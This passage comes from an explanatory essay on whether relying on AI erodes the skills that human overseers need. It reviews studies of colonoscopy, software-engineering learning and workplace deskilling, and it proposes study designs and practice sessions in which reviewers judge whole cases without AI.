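The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But they weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the centres did many more examinations in the second, so tiredness could account for part of the fall. The margin of error is also wide, ranging from a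 drop of less than 2 percentage points to one of more than 10. The result is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the loss.

The study also measured something slightly different from oversight. The doctors had to find growths without the AI, whereas an overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong. Someone could get worse at finding growths and stay good at noticing the AI's mistakes, though both depend on recognising a growth.

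*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a January 2026 paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, gives firmer evidence about learning. In a randomised experiment, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is close to what an overseer of coding agents does. The assisted group finished only slightly sooner, and that difference could have been due to chance.

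How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who handed over all the coding, or came to rely on the assistant to fix their errors, averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent or more. However, the engineers chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The experiment also covered only one short session with an unfamiliar tool, so it can't show whether experts lose skills they already have.

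### Losing a skill and no longer needing it

People often use "deskilling" to mean either that a job requires less skill or that workers lose skill. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems* reviewed studies in which AI helped weaker workers more than strong ones. In one, a chat assistant raised the productivity of customer-service staff by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled workers, while the most skilled gained very little. The assistant made skill less necessary for the job, as Braverman would have expected, but the study doesn't show that any workers became less able.

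Another case they describe is closer to what an overseer should fear. Accountants at one company had relied for years on software to carry out a process. The company replaced it with a less automated package and only then learned that no one there could do the process unaided.

Some uses of AI do raise the demand for skill. In a study of credit-card sales, an AI system made the first calls and passed the people who seemed interested to human agents, who handled the harder conversations. The best agents were then 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, partly because they could answer questions their training hadn't covered. Crowston and Bolici also mention a system that improved novices' skills by showing them how experts organise their knowledge and explaining its advice. They suggest that AI tends to level people's performance when its output is easy to assess and needs little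 editing. An approval screen that shows one small answer with two buttons fits that description well.

Checking can be a form of practice if the checker has to work something out. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, propose that people keep and develop expertise when they actively question AI output, for example by asking why it took one approach and comparing it with another, but learn little from a quick look for obvious faults. They expect the way people check to matter most for those with middling experience, who can sense that something is wrong but can't always say why. They offer these ideas as propositions for others to test. In their early interviews with 16 people who used AI to write research software, one person said they didn't look into the code until the results failed "a sniff test", a check that misses errors that produce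 believable results.

### Overseers who see only fragments

None of these studies followed people whose whole job was to judge fragments of an AI system's work. The doctors examined entire patients, and the engineers wrote complete programs. The accountants come closest because they lost their understanding of a process that software did for them, but they weren't checking its parts. So we don't know whether months of approving single steps make someone worse at noticing that the whole is wrong, or how quickly that would happen. Fragment work may do little harm to someone who already knows the whole job well, and the people at risk may be those who have never done anything else.

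A study could settle much of this. Forty reviewers with similar experience would first judge complete cases, some with planted faults in how the parts fit together. For the next six months, half of them would see only parts, while the other half would spend one day a week on complete cases. Then everyone would judge new complete cases. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the colonoscopy study would take roughly 800 verdicts per group, or 40 per reviewer, and somewhat more because verdicts from the same person tend to be similar.

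In the meantime, designers have to act on reasonable guesses. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay from July 2026, proposes that people who supervise AI should regularly work without it, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It would make sense for a reviewer who normally checks fragments to use these sessions to do a whole case, from the original question to the verdict, and only then see how the workflow had split it. This keeps the reviewer's skill in use and may expose a question that the workflow left out. If the cases have known answers, the designer can also track each reviewer's ability over time. A reviewer whose scores stay steady on fragments but fall on whole cases needs more whole cases, and someone else should sign off on the final verdicts until the scores recover.
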